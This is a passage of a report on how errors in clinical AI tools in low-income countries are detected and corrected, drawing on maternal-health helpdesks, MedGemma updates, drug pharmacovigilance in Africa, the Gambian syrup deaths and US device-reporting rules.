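The largest locally adapted service with published details is PROMPTS, which sends free text messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit based in Nairobi, runs it with governments and partners in Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania and Nigeria. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, an entry for an innovation prize, reports more than 15,000 questions a day and describes the model as adapted from Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

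Jacaranda had a helpdesk before it had the model. Its technology director told IDRC, a Canadian research funder, that the company had meant to send one-way reminders but accidentally set up a two-way service, and only realised when mothers began texting back. Staff then had to build a helpdesk quickly.

Software now reads each message first and assigns it a subject and a priority. In the trial reported in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, about 86 percent of messages received automated guidance. The rest went to trained agents, who work around the clock and answer the most urgent within a minute. A nurse phones the mother about high-priority questions, according to AWS's *Jacaranda Health case study*.

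It is less clear whether anyone checks the automated replies. When Jacaranda extended its earlier model, UlizaLlama, to five African languages, staff reviewed and edited the replies before sending them, according to Jacaranda Health's *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages*. AWS, which supplies Jacaranda's computing, reports that people are involved in every task that uses AI. But MIT Solve's page and IDRC's *Scaling health care access* both describe common questions as answered automatically. None of these sources reports how many automated replies staff review, what share are wrong or how many incidents have occurred.

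The most dangerous failure would be for the software to misclassify an emergency as a routine question, because the message would then never reach a nurse. If 86 percent of today's messages get automated replies, the software answers about 12,900 a day. If 1 in 1,000 of those came from a woman who needed urgent care, the helpdesk would miss about 13 women a day.

IDinsight's *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare* describes a small version of Gemma trained to spot urgent messages from mothers. Most messages aren't urgent, so a model that labelled them all routine would score well on accuracy while missing every urgent one. IDinsight therefore also reports how well the model separates urgent messages from the rest.

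Random checks would find missed emergencies only slowly. A doctor reading 100 automated replies a week at the Rwandan fee would cost about US$48,000 a year. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* reports that PROMPTS spends US$2.50 per mother, so the same money would cover roughly 19,000 mothers. If the doctor found no missed emergencies in a year, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,700 replies, or seven missed emergencies a day. Jacaranda, which already surveys mothers about their care, would probably learn more by finding women who had serious complications and looking up what they had texted beforehand.

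Jacaranda adapts the model itself. It built UlizaLlama on Meta's Llama and now uses Gemma, so test results for the old model don't apply to the new one. For its expansion to Nigeria with EHA Clinics, the organisation behind the Kano study, it trained the model on Hausa and Yoruba. eHealth Africa reports that Jacaranda was also adjusting how the helpdesk classifies Nigerian mothers' questions. A team making such a change would need to retest whether the software detects emergencies, because a woman in Kano may describe heavy bleeding in words that Kenyan mothers don't use.

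### MedGemma on phones in Uganda

Crane AI Labs built EaseHealth, an app that runs offline on Android phones and uses a compressed, further trained version of MedGemma 4B. Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes a five-day field test at 15 health facilities in Luweero District. The 268 participating health workers completed at least 87 assessments, about one for every three workers.

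Google's published account describes one case in detail, in which the app flagged a risk of eclampsia during a four-hour delivery and the midwife investigated and ruled it out. Crane's clinical partners verified this case. The account doesn't include the number of other assessments they reviewed or a count of errors or incidents. Even if all 87 assessments had been harmless, the true rate of harmful ones could be as high as about 1 in 29.

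Crane's app gives no drug doses, which removes one source of serious mistakes. Prompt changes and filters reduced invented content by 62 percent, but how much remains is unclear without the starting rate. The app also attaches a confidence score to every assessment. Crane would need to test whether low scores correspond to wrong answers, since the models' own confidence was nearly useless for identifying errors in the study of five languages. The project's next phase includes validating the app's clinical accuracy.

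Crane, not Google, is responsible for finding and fixing any failures. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), people who deploy MedGemma accept it as is and must cover Google's costs if someone sues over an injury. Anyone who passes the model on must also pass on the restrictions, mark the files they modified and seek approval from health regulators where the law requires it. The terms don't require anyone to tell Google about a harmful answer or to tell later users about a correction.

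Google also reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise", and may end the agreement if a regulator might treat Google as the manufacturer. The user must then delete every copy. Google can therefore withdraw the legal right to use a downloaded model, but an app on a disconnected phone would keep working.

Google also doesn't know who is using MedGemma in a clinic. People must log in and accept the terms to download it from Hugging Face, according to Google's *medgemma-4b-it* page, but Google doesn't log what they do with it afterwards. They can also pass copies on. At least one other Hugging Face account has posted a copy of a later version, with Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card*.

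### How one correction reaches a clinic

Google released MedGemma 4B on 20 May 2025 and corrected it on 9 July. Most applications start from the instruction-tuned version, whose vocabulary lacked a marker for the end of an image. This made it slightly worse at tasks that combined images and text but did not affect text-only tasks. Google describes the fault as subtle, and a clinician reading a single X-ray report would have had little chance of noticing it.

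A hospital team might have downloaded the model in June 2025 and trained it on local chest X-rays. Google advises users to sign up for a newsletter to keep up with new releases. The team might also have seen the fix on the developer forum or in the release notes at the bottom of the model card. If nobody checked, the team would have kept using the faulty copy.

After hearing about the fix, the team would need to know which version it had started from, since the corrected version is 1.0.1. This is easy if someone recorded it, but harder if the team used a copy compressed by a third party, which Google suggests as a way to save money. In that case, the third party would have to apply the fix and compress the model again before the team could use it.

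Installing the corrected file would also erase the team's training, which is stored in the old copy. The team would have to train the corrected model on its X-rays, compress the result and repeat its tests. If it had kept its LoRA parameters in a separate file, it could try attaching them to the corrected model. This would avoid retraining, but the team would still have to repeat its tests because the parameters were fitted to the faulty model.

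The computing needed to train a model probably costs less than testing it. IDinsight's small model took 36 to 48 GPU-hours per training session, which comes to less than US$150 at an assumed US$3 an hour. A test on the scale of HelpMum's would cost about US$7,300 in doctors' time. A larger model would cost more to train, but a team on a small budget is still more likely to skip the tests than the training.

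Google offers a pre-trained version of MedGemma 4B for teams that want to do more of the training themselves, but those teams had no fix to install. Google explains in a forum notice, *Bug fix in MedGemma 4B-IT*, that it has no plans to update that version because it hasn't noticed any significant loss of performance. A team using it for X-rays from an old machine would have to check for itself whether performance has dropped.

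New releases create the same work. In January 2026, Google released MedGemma 1.5 only in the 4B size, according to Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, so users of the 27B model stayed on version 1. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* reports that the new model's score on patient records rose from 68 to 90 percent, which more than reversed the loss from the original medical training. A clinic with an adapted copy of version 1 gets none of that improvement until someone repeats the adaptation on the new version.

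OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o for its users in about 24 hours. Google took 50 days to publish a corrected file for MedGemma and has no direct way to know how many faulty copies are still running.

### What Meditron's clinicians reviewed

The Meditron project has involved more clinicians than any of these services. On its MOOVE platform, clinicians write difficult cases and compare two models' answers. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, recruited 241 clinicians from 22 specialties, who wrote more than 3,700 cases and made over 12,500 assessments. The hospital used these cases and assessments to adapt and test a 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron. At the Rwandan fee, 12,500 assessments would cost about US$115,000.

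For MeditronFO, four clinicians with experience in fields such as humanitarian response and primary care rewrote the instructions for generating training examples. They caught a problem that engineers might have missed, which was that an instruction to avoid outdated treatments could backfire where an older treatment is the only one available.

One clinician then read 60 of the training examples and rejected ten. With a sample that small, the true share of bad examples could have been from about 9 to 28 percent. The EPFL team changed its process to remove the kinds of error the clinician had found, then had two language models screen a sample of the new examples. The models still flagged about one in ten, but they were unreliable, catching only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims.

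The team used language models instead of clinicians to judge the finished models, after checking these judges against 576 earlier comparisons on which all the clinicians had agreed. Clinicians agreed with one another least when choosing the safer of two answers, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect. If a hospital asks one doctor whether its adapted model is safe, another doctor may disagree.

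The EPFL team retrains the models but does not intend them for clinical use, so it has published no incident figures. It also offers no evidence that the models would be safe in a clinic. The Rwandan benchmark is a reason for caution, because Rutunda and colleagues found that an older version of Meditron gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda.

### Who has the staff for it

In its guidance, Google recommends running an open model yourself if you are building a regulated clinical product in which strict control over changes is essential to safety. But it also recommends considering its hosted Gemini models before running the largest open ones, because engineering and maintenance often make self-hosting more expensive.

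The case for local control is strongest for the middle steps of a repair. A local team can keep the exact model that failed, find out which of its own changes caused the failure, and correct it without asking anyone. It can also train the model in a language that no vendor has prioritized. These are large advantages for a health ministry that expects to use a tool for ten years, because a hosted model may be available for only two.

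But someone has to notice the failure first, and owning the model doesn't help with that. Even a well-connected research project like *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, could not have clinicians check every language because their workloads made them too hard to recruit. PATH lists limited local capacity for oversight among the main risks of using these models in poorer countries. The founder of the Nigerian platform, who built it alone, would also have to watch for upstream fixes.

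A shared service would ease the shortage. One team could adapt a model for a whole country, run it on a central server and correct it for every clinic at once, much as Jacaranda does for mothers. The clinics would again depend on an internet connection and another organisation's staff, but that organisation would answer to the health ministry and would keep the records and the power to fix the model. A clinic with no internet would still need a copy on a phone or local computer, and a way to update it.

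An operator with one engineer and no doctor to review answers would probably do better with a dated version of a hosted model and a saved set of test cases. If HelpMum had skipped its doctors' review, it could have given mothers a vaccination chatbot worse than the free model it started from.

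## What drug safety monitoring in poorer countries has shown

Like the Kenyan trial of Penda's tool, trials of new medicines are usually too small to rule out rare harm, so health ministries look for it by collecting reports from many clinics. This is a large part of pharmacovigilance, which means detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines already in use. The evidence concerns drugs and vaccines, not language models, but it shows what happens when a poor country asks busy health workers to report suspected harm.

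### From a suspected reaction to a warning

The World Health Organization (WHO) started its drug monitoring programme in 1968 with ten member countries. It was a response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb malformations in an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 babies, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. The first two African countries joined only in 1992, as *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Africa* (2016) notes. A report passes through these steps:

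1. A health worker or patient suspects that a medicine caused a reaction.
2. That person fills in a form that identifies at least the patient, the reporter, the medicine and the event.
3. The national pharmacovigilance centre checks the report and enters it in a database. For serious cases, an expert committee judges whether the medicine was the likely cause.
4. The centre sends the report to VigiBase, WHO's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs.
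5. Analysts look for medicines and events that appear together unusually often. Such a pattern is a signal, which calls for investigation.
6. If the investigation supports the signal, the regulator can issue a warning, change the product information, recall the product or withdraw it.

In drug safety monitoring, the person filing a report needs only to suspect that a drug caused harm. People who can see many reports then work out the cause. The same approach would suit language models, because a nurse may know that a patient got worse after following a model's advice without knowing what was wrong with the advice.

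### How analysts recognise a signal

Uppsala's analysts compare the number of reports they have with the number they would expect by chance. R Documentation's *Information component* gives the formula for the statistic they use:

IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

O is the observed number of reports that name both the drug and the event. E is the number expected if the two were unrelated. To get E, analysts multiply the number of reports that name the drug by the number that name the event, then divide by the total number of reports in the database. An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, and each additional point means about twice as many. Adding 0.5 to both O and E pulls the result towards zero when there are few reports, so that a coincidence isn't mistaken for a real link.

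Suppose a global database holds 40 million reports, of which 2,000 name a certain drug and 40,000 name liver failure. Analysts would expect 2,000 × 40,000 / 40 million = 2 reports that name both. If a national database holds 5,000 reports, of which 10 name the drug and 10 name liver failure, the expected number is 10 × 10 / 5,000 = 0.02.

| | Global database | National database |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reports (O) | 12 | 2 |
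| Expected reports (E) | 2 | 0.02 |
| IC | log₂(12.5 / 2.5) = 2.3 | log₂(2.5 / 0.52) = 2.3 |
| Lower 95% bound | 1.4 | −0.3 |

The lower bound of the IC is the base-2 logarithm of the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with shape O + 0.5 and rate E + 0.5. In the global database, the lower bound is well above zero, so the pattern deserves investigation. The national database has the same IC and a hundred times as many reports as expected, but its lower bound is below zero, so the national centre can't confirm the signal from its own data.

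With two reports, the lower bound would stay below zero however small the expected number was, but a third would raise it to 0.7. (The documentation puts the minimum at more than three reports, but its formula gives a positive lower bound with three if the expected number is below about 0.34.) In a small country, a signal can therefore fail to appear because one nurse didn't send in a form.

A single duplicate report can also create a false signal. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, removed apparent duplicates from VigiBase, leaving 39.5 million of its 42.4 million reports.

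Small countries can overcome the problem by combining their data. *Empowering African Expertise* (2025) describes an African Union group that looks for vaccine safety signals across Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which together have about 35 percent of Africa's population.

### How few reports arrive

According to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database, VigiBase held over 40 million reports from more than 160 countries by the end of 2024. Africa has always supplied very few of them. *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) puts its share at 0.88 percent in September 2015 and 1.1 percent in October 2023. At the end of 2025, Panajotovikj and Mestres put the share from WHO's African Region at 1.6 percent. Their figure excludes reports on COVID-19 vaccines, so the rise since 2023 may be smaller than it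 looks.

The region has about 15 percent of the world's people, so even 1.6 percent is about a tenth of what its population would suggest. People there also take fewer medicines, which explains some of the gap. But *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dhakal, 2025) cites a review in which drug reactions accounted for a median of 5.5 percent of hospital admissions in developing countries and 6.3 percent in developed ones. Reactions seem to be nearly as common among hospital patients in poorer countries, so under-reporting probably explains much of the gap.

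Most evidence of under-reporting is indirect, because measuring it directly would mean counting reactions that nobody reported. Stegmann, Jusot and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and lessons learned from four years of planning and implementing pharmacovigilance*, cite a 2018 assessment of Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, which found that at most 1 percent of health facilities in each country had sent the national centre a report. Malawi, with 18 million people, recorded 22 reports between 2000 and 2016, and none in some years.

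Health workers gave Stegmann and colleagues several reasons for not reporting. Some feared a lawsuit, or thought that reporting an abscess at an injection site would make them look incompetent. Others considered reactions normal and didn't know they were supposed to report them. In Malawi, the form for drug reactions was three pages long.

Fear of blame could be an even bigger obstacle to reporting with language models than with drugs. A clinician who reports a reaction to a correctly prescribed drug has done nothing wrong, but one who reports a model's harmful advice may have to admit to following it.

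The reports that poorer countries do send are often good. Dhakal found that 44 percent of reports from the least developed countries fell below a standard threshold for completeness, compared with 82 percent from the most developed. Doctors and pharmacists write about two-thirds of the reports from the least developed countries, whereas consumers write nearly half of those from the most developed. Lack of training therefore doesn't seem to stop health workers from describing a reaction properly once they decide to report it.

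### Four years of strengthening work

Stegmann and colleagues describe an attempt to increase reporting of adverse drug reactions in Malawi, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The drug company GSK ran it from 2016 with PATH and the three health ministries, and several GSK employees helped write the account. Trainers taught health workers at their own clinics how to recognise and report reactions, and local coordinators then visited and phoned them.

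In Malawi, staff sent 228 drug safety reports in the first 18 months of a project and 511 in 30 months, far more than the earlier figure of 22 in 17 years. By month 30 the project had trained more than 1,000 health workers, so this was still only about one report for every two people trained.

In Côte d'Ivoire, the project trained 1,247 health workers in 18 months, and about 80 percent of the spontaneous reports from that period came from facilities with trained staff. The pandemic ended the Congolese project after seven months, by which time 102 people had completed the training and the centre had received 42 reports. The project had no comparison group, but training is the obvious explanation for an increase as large as Malawi's.

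Getting the reports to the capital was harder. Only two of Malawi's first 228 reports reached the national centre within 48 hours, and the average delay was one to two months. Some of the reports that clinics posted in pre-paid envelopes during the first three months never arrived. Sending reports by WhatsApp and using a one-page form helped. Reports then waited at the centre because Malawi had nobody to enter them in the database until 20 months into the project.

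OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days, so a paper report about GPT-4o that is delayed by one to two months would be of little use unless the clinic had saved the model's reply.

The final step, judging whether medicines had caused the reactions, barely happened. Côte d'Ivoire had an expert committee for this, but it didn't meet once in 18 months because of a lack of money and coordination. Malawi set up and trained a committee during the project, but it couldn't meet for the same reasons.

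The gains in reporting lasted. Malawi has since passed 1,000 reports, and Côte d'Ivoire sent more than 3,000 to VigiBase in the two and a half years after its training ended. COVID-19 vaccination increased reporting worldwide in those years, so not all of the gains are due to the project. Stegmann and colleagues now recommend at least three years of work, after six to twelve months of preparation. They warn that pharmacovigilance in the region often stalls when outside funding ends.

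### Reports that nobody analyses

Menang and colleagues studied what happens to reports after a country collects them. They interviewed nine specialists in eight countries between November 2021 and July 2022, then surveyed 50 people in 34 low- and middle-income countries. Most worked for regulators or national pharmacovigilance centres, and three-quarters were in sub-Saharan Africa.

| Procedure | Share of survey respondents who said their country had it |
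|---|---|
| Collecting reports | 100% |
| Detecting signals | 54% |
| Weighing a medicine's benefits against its risks | 28% |

These are shares of respondents, not countries, and some countries had two or three respondents. Even so, the drop from 100 to 28 percent is too large to be due to the sample alone. Half of the respondents didn't know what proportion of their country's reports anyone had analysed. When asked how often their country looked for signals, 44 percent didn't know and 18 percent said it never did.

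Twenty-six of them nevertheless said that their country had enough capacity for analysis, but only nine of those 26 could say who analysed the reports that didn't go to the expert committee. A ministry that asks its staff whether they can monitor language models might get an equally optimistic answer. It would learn more by asking to see the last safety signal they found.

Regulators in poorer countries make most of their drug safety decisions by following richer countries rather than using local reports. This is a sensible way to save money when both countries use the same drug. It works less well for drugs used mainly in poorer countries, or where genes or other illnesses change the risk.

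Relying on foreign regulators' decisions would work even less well for language models than for drugs. A foreign regulator might find a general fault in a vendor-managed model, and Kenya could act on it. But no foreign regulator will test Penda's prompt, or how the model answers in Kinyarwanda. A model that a local team has adapted may not exist anywhere else, so there would be no foreign decision to follow.

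Some poorer countries have found drug safety signals themselves. Menang and colleagues cite reports from Eritrea of movement disorders in children and young adults who took the malaria drug artesunate-amodiaquine, and from Uganda of high blood sugar in HIV patients on dolutegravir. Eritrea is small and poor, yet in August 2022 it accounted for 7.9 percent of reports from the African Region. Stegmann and colleagues attribute its success to national commitment, including a campaign that reached more than 95 percent of the country's health workers.

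### Surveillance that disease programmes paid for

Spontaneous reports can't show how common a reaction is, because nobody knows how many patients took the drug without reporting anything. Active surveillance solves this by following a defined group. One form is cohort event monitoring, in which staff enrol patients who start a medicine and record whatever happens to their health, whether or not anyone suspects the drug. If 20 of 10,000 patients develop jaundice, the rate is 1 in 500, and the team can compare it with the rate among similar patients on another drug.

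Following patients costs much more than waiting for report forms, and in Africa the money has often come from programmes for particular diseases. Zimbabwe used cohort event monitoring for artemisinin-based malaria drugs from 2008 to 2010, and followed people who received the H1N1 influenza vaccine from 2009 to 2012 (Masuka and Khoza, 2020, *An analysis of the trends, characteristics, scope, and performance*). The malaria data went into separate software, so they never became part of the VigiBase records that Masuka and Khoza analysed.

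In 2012, Zimbabwe added a cheaper method called targeted spontaneous reporting. Mentors visit busy HIV and tuberculosis clinics and encourage staff, especially nurses, to report reactions to the drugs they give. Staff still choose whether to report, so the method falls between spontaneous reporting and active surveillance. It supplied 2,909 (71.5 percent) of the 4,071 reports that Zimbabwe sent to VigiBase between 1993 and 2017. Vaccine surveillance supplied 16.7 percent and ordinary spontaneous reporting 11.9 percent.

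The method works, including for nurses, who wrote 68 percent of the reports. But the reports came mainly from programmes with funding. Antiretroviral drugs appeared in 62.9 percent of reports, and only 1.8 percent concerned patients over 65, although diabetes and high blood pressure are becoming more common in Zimbabwe.

If AI monitoring develops in the same way, it will cover the tools with wealthy backers. The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan trial of Penda's vendor-managed tool, but a Nigerian platform with one founder may find nobody to fund similar follow-up.

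The funded programmes didn't produce faster reports, either. In Zimbabwe, the median time from a reaction to its entry in VigiBase was 548 days, or 18 months. On average, targeted reports took longer than spontaneous ones, and vaccine reports took longest. If reports about a hosted model took as long, at least half of those about its final 18 months would reach the global database after the vendor had retired it.

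### The contaminated syrups in The Gambia

On 21 June 2022, a shipment of children's medicines arrived in The Gambia from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in Haryana, India. Four syrups in the shipment contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. Diethylene glycol is an ingredient in antifreeze and brake fluid, and manufacturers sometimes substitute it for more expensive solvents. The body converts it into an acid that destroys the kidneys. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* counts at least 15 major outbreaks of this poisoning since 1937.

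Parents bought the syrups for coughs, colds and vomiting. Within weeks, a children's kidney specialist at the Edward Francis Small Teaching Hospital in Banjul was seeing young children who had stopped passing urine. On 26 July, the specialist alerted the health ministry. Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023), in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*, give the dates of what followed:

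| Date in 2022 | Event | Days after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | The ministry asks the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for help | 28 |
| 7 September | The ministry advises the public to stop using all paracetamol syrups | 43 |
| 16 September | It extends the advice to promethazine syrups, and the CDC team arrives | 52 |
| 4 October | It suspends imports from Maiden and asks health workers to stop using the company's products | 70 |
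| 5 October | WHO issues a worldwide alert | 71 |

By 12 August, health facilities had reported 37 cases and 30 deaths. By 29 September, there were 78 suspected cases and 66 deaths. All 15 children known to have had dialysis died.

The Gambia didn't routinely count kidney injuries, so the specialist had to judge from experience that the number was abnormal. The first symptoms were usually fever, vomiting or diarrhoea, which have many other causes. Investigators also asked about food and recent flooding, which can spread kidney-damaging infections.

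Identifying the product was especially difficult. The CDC and ministry team interviewed caregivers in their homes, on average 33 days after a child's death. All 26 caregivers in the analysis had given the child a syrup, but many couldn't remember which. Nearly half of the children had taken four or more medicines. Only 14 caregivers could name the manufacturer of even one medicine, and eight of those named the same company.

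Laboratory tests provided the strongest evidence. The ministry and WHO had 23 samples tested, and import records then showed that every contaminated product had entered the country on 21 June. Bastani and colleagues don't name the laboratories, but note that poor countries may lack the staff and money to monitor and test imported drugs. The ministry, the Red Cross and other organisations then went from house to house to collect the syrups, and broadcast warnings on radio and television and in places of worship.

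In December, a WHO-led team compared 63 of the sick children with 258 healthy children from the same neighbourhoods. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59 percent of the sick children and 6 percent of the healthy ones had taken at least one of the four syrups.

In Bastani and colleagues' account, one specialist noticed the outbreak because the injury was severe and unusual, and because children from six of the country's seven health regions went to the same hospital. National reaction reports play no part in that account. Bad advice from a model would rarely be so easy to notice. If a model fails to recommend oxygen for a baby with pneumonia, the death looks like any other death from pneumonia, and the next one may happen in a different district.

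Hospitals might still catch some of these failures. Bastani and colleagues recommend event-based surveillance, in which officials follow up reports of unusual events from informal sources such as rumours and phone calls. A ministry could extend this to AI tools at very little cost by telling hospital doctors whom to phone and adding a question to referral forms about whether anyone used a model for advice on the patient's care.

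### What a report about a model would need

In The Gambia, the ministry had to warn people against all paracetamol syrups because it didn't yet know which products were poisonous. With the product name and batch number, it could have acted sooner and more narrowly. Standard reporting doesn't guarantee that information. The four essential items on a form include the medicine but not the batch number. The list that Masuka and Khoza describe for scoring a report's completeness also omits the batch number, so a report could get a full score without identifying the batch.

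A report about a language model needs the exact version, the prompt and the language of the exchange, just as a report about a medicine needs the batch. "GPT-4o gave the wrong dose" is about as useful as "a cough syrup made the child ill". If the model was adapted locally, the report would also need to identify the copy, including any compression and added guidelines. Health workers can't be expected to know these details, so the software should attach them to the report automatically, together with the notes and the model's reply.

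Failing to record a model's version would do the most harm when the model changes. A manufacturer normally needs a regulator's permission to change an approved drug's formula, and the batch number shows when a bottle was made. But a vendor can replace the version behind a general model name overnight, and the tool will look the same to clinic staff.

Suppose health workers normally report two wrong doses a month from a certain model, which is also the number expected by chance. A faulty update then leads to 12 reports in one month, before the vendor replaces it. If the reports include the model's version, O is 12 and E is 2 for the faulty version, which gives the clear signal from the first example. If they include only the model's name, analysts looking at the whole year see 34 reports where they expected 24. The IC falls to 0.5, with a lower bound just below zero, so the analysts no longer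 detect a signal.

The statistic would have another weakness with language models. VigiBase covers thousands of drugs, so reports about one drug stand out against the rest, but a few models might account for nearly all the reports about clinical AI. If one model accounted for 90 percent of them, it would also be expected to account for 90 percent of the reports of any given failure. Even if every report of that failure named the model, the observed number would be only 1.11 times the expected number. Analysts would need to compare versions, prompts or languages, or count how often clinics used the model and calculate a rate.

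Use should be easier to count with models than with drugs. Nobody knows how many children in The Gambia took the syrups, but a vendor or a server can count every request to a model. A phone running a model offline can also store a count, although someone has to collect it.

### What the 2026 resolution covers

In May 2026, WHO's member states adopted a resolution on pharmacovigilance, WHA79.11, which Health Policy Watch describes as the first substantive update at this level since 1963. Under the resolution, as summarised in WHO's *79th World Health Assembly adopts resolution to strengthen pharmacovigilance* (2026), governments should strengthen and connect their systems for monitoring medicines, vaccines and "other health technologies", train more staff, improve their regulators and make more use of digital tools. Governments also committed to giving patients a way to report, according to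 WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

The resolution treats AI mainly as an aid to surveillance. It calls on countries to use AI and machine learning to detect signals "in a safe, transparent and ethical manner", according to Health Policy Watch. WHO's summaries don't mention monitoring AI tools for harm they cause. A government could argue that "other health technologies" includes a language model that advises on treatment, but WHO's statement doesn't define the phrase. Where the law treats such a model as a medical device, device rules would probably matter more.

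AI could help with the backlog that Menang and colleagues found. It could sort reports and flag those an expert should read first, but it can't analyse reports that nobody sends or fund committee meetings.

The resolution isn't binding and provides no funding. WHO will report on progress in 2028, 2030 and 2032. Global aid for health fell by 21 percent between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the United States cut its contribution by 67 percent. In Zimbabwe, most drug safety reports came through a method that depended largely on donor-funded HIV and tuberculosis programmes. Countries that rely on similar programmes may send fewer reports in the next few years, as their clinics begin to use language models.

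## Medical device surveillance and the legal duty to report

In Malawi and Zimbabwe, health workers voluntarily sent most drug safety reports. Medical device law puts the main duty on the manufacturer, which must investigate complaints and report serious problems to the regulator. This would suit language models fairly well, because a software firm is better able than a nurse to find out why a program gave a dangerous answer. But the duty applies only if the law treats the model as a medical device and someone as its manufacturer. For many tools that clinics in poorer countries use, at least one of these conditions is unsettled.

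### What a device manufacturer has to do

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describe the duties in the United States, where the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The process usually goes like this:

1. A user complains about a device, and the manufacturer investigates.
2. The manufacturer decides whether it has to report the event. It must report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.
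3. It sends the report within 30 days, or within five if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.
4. The FDA adds the report to a public database called MAUDE.
5. If the device needs fixing, the manufacturer corrects it, warns users or recalls it. For software, a recall may only mean installing a new version.

Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report some events. Individual health professionals and patients may report, but don't have to.

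In Europe, a manufacturer that corrects a fault sends users a field safety notice explaining the problem and what to do about it. National regulators publish these notices on their websites, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

The US duty covers some near misses, because a malfunction can be reportable even if nobody was hurt. If Penda's tool were a US device, its manufacturer would probably have had to report that red alerts sometimes didn't appear on the screen.

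Manufacturers still depend on users for information. DarioHealth, which sells a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, told the FDA that one user had refused to help troubleshoot, leaving the company with too little information to investigate. A firm investigating a language model would have the same problem if the clinic hadn't saved the model's reply.

### When a wrong answer isn't a malfunction

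The US reporting system began with hardware such as stents and hip implants. A malfunction means the device failed to perform as intended. This is fairly easy to recognise when a part breaks, but much harder when the device is software that people expect to be wrong sometimes.

Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 percent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still be working properly, since one in five patients with that result should be healthy. Suppose it gives 80 percent to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. About 80 should have had it, give or take 8, so the software is clearly faulty, but nobody reporting on a single patient could have known that.

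Language models have the same problem. Doctors rated 4.2 percent of the red alerts they reviewed in Penda's trial as unsafe or inappropriate. A manufacturer whose instructions disclosed that rate could argue that any one bad alert was part of the tool's expected performance. Applying the US definition to failures of this kind gives roughly these results:

| Failure | Would it fit a malfunction report? |
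|---|---|
| A red alert never reaches the screen | Yes, if a repeat could cause serious harm |
| The model recommends an unsafe drug once | Arguable |
| The model makes more mistakes in one language than in another | Probably not, because no single event shows it |
| Clinicians ignore the tool because its advice is unhelpful | No |

Babic and colleagues describe a case like the last one, in which doctors ignore a triage tool that doesn't help them. The doctors have no reason to complain, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator hears about it.

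MAUDE also has no way to record that a manufacturer changed a device's training data, or that hospitals began using it on patients unlike those it was tested on. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report such changes every three months. A report about a language model would need to identify the version of the underlying model as well as the integrator's product.

People often leave the existing fields blank. Of the reports that Babic and colleagues examined, all lacked the location of the event and 32 percent lacked the date, compared with 90 percent and 22 percent of reports on devices in general.

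The FDA is considering other ways to find faults that appear only across many patients. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change any policy. The paper's suggestions for monitoring include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of output and watching for declining performance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Lenz, who advises device companies, thinks some of these suggestions may require new legal powers. The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech*).

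### What the US reports and recalls reveal

Babic and colleagues studied 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared, and linked them to 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023. They write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent of the reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI.

The 98 percent looks too high. In the paper's own breakdown by product type, the four types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82 percent, so no four devices could account for more than that. It is therefore doubtful that reports on AI devices are more concentrated than reports on other devices. They are still very concentrated, since two types, represented by a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and DarioHealth's glucose meter, account for 63 percent.

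This doesn't mean those two products are especially dangerous. Their manufacturers may be more conscientious about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but in both cases emergency alerts had failed to reach the right people.

The official categories can also mislead. Manufacturers classed two of the 943 reports as deaths, but in both cases the family had indicated that the device wasn't to blame. HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, reported an injury after a patient with a falsely reassuring result needed urgent treatment. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

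Recalls are a better sign that something was wrong, because someone has decided the product needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study in JAMA Health Forum. Ren and colleagues did a similar study of 903 devices, with data up to August 2024, and added field safety notices from 18 European countries.

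| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
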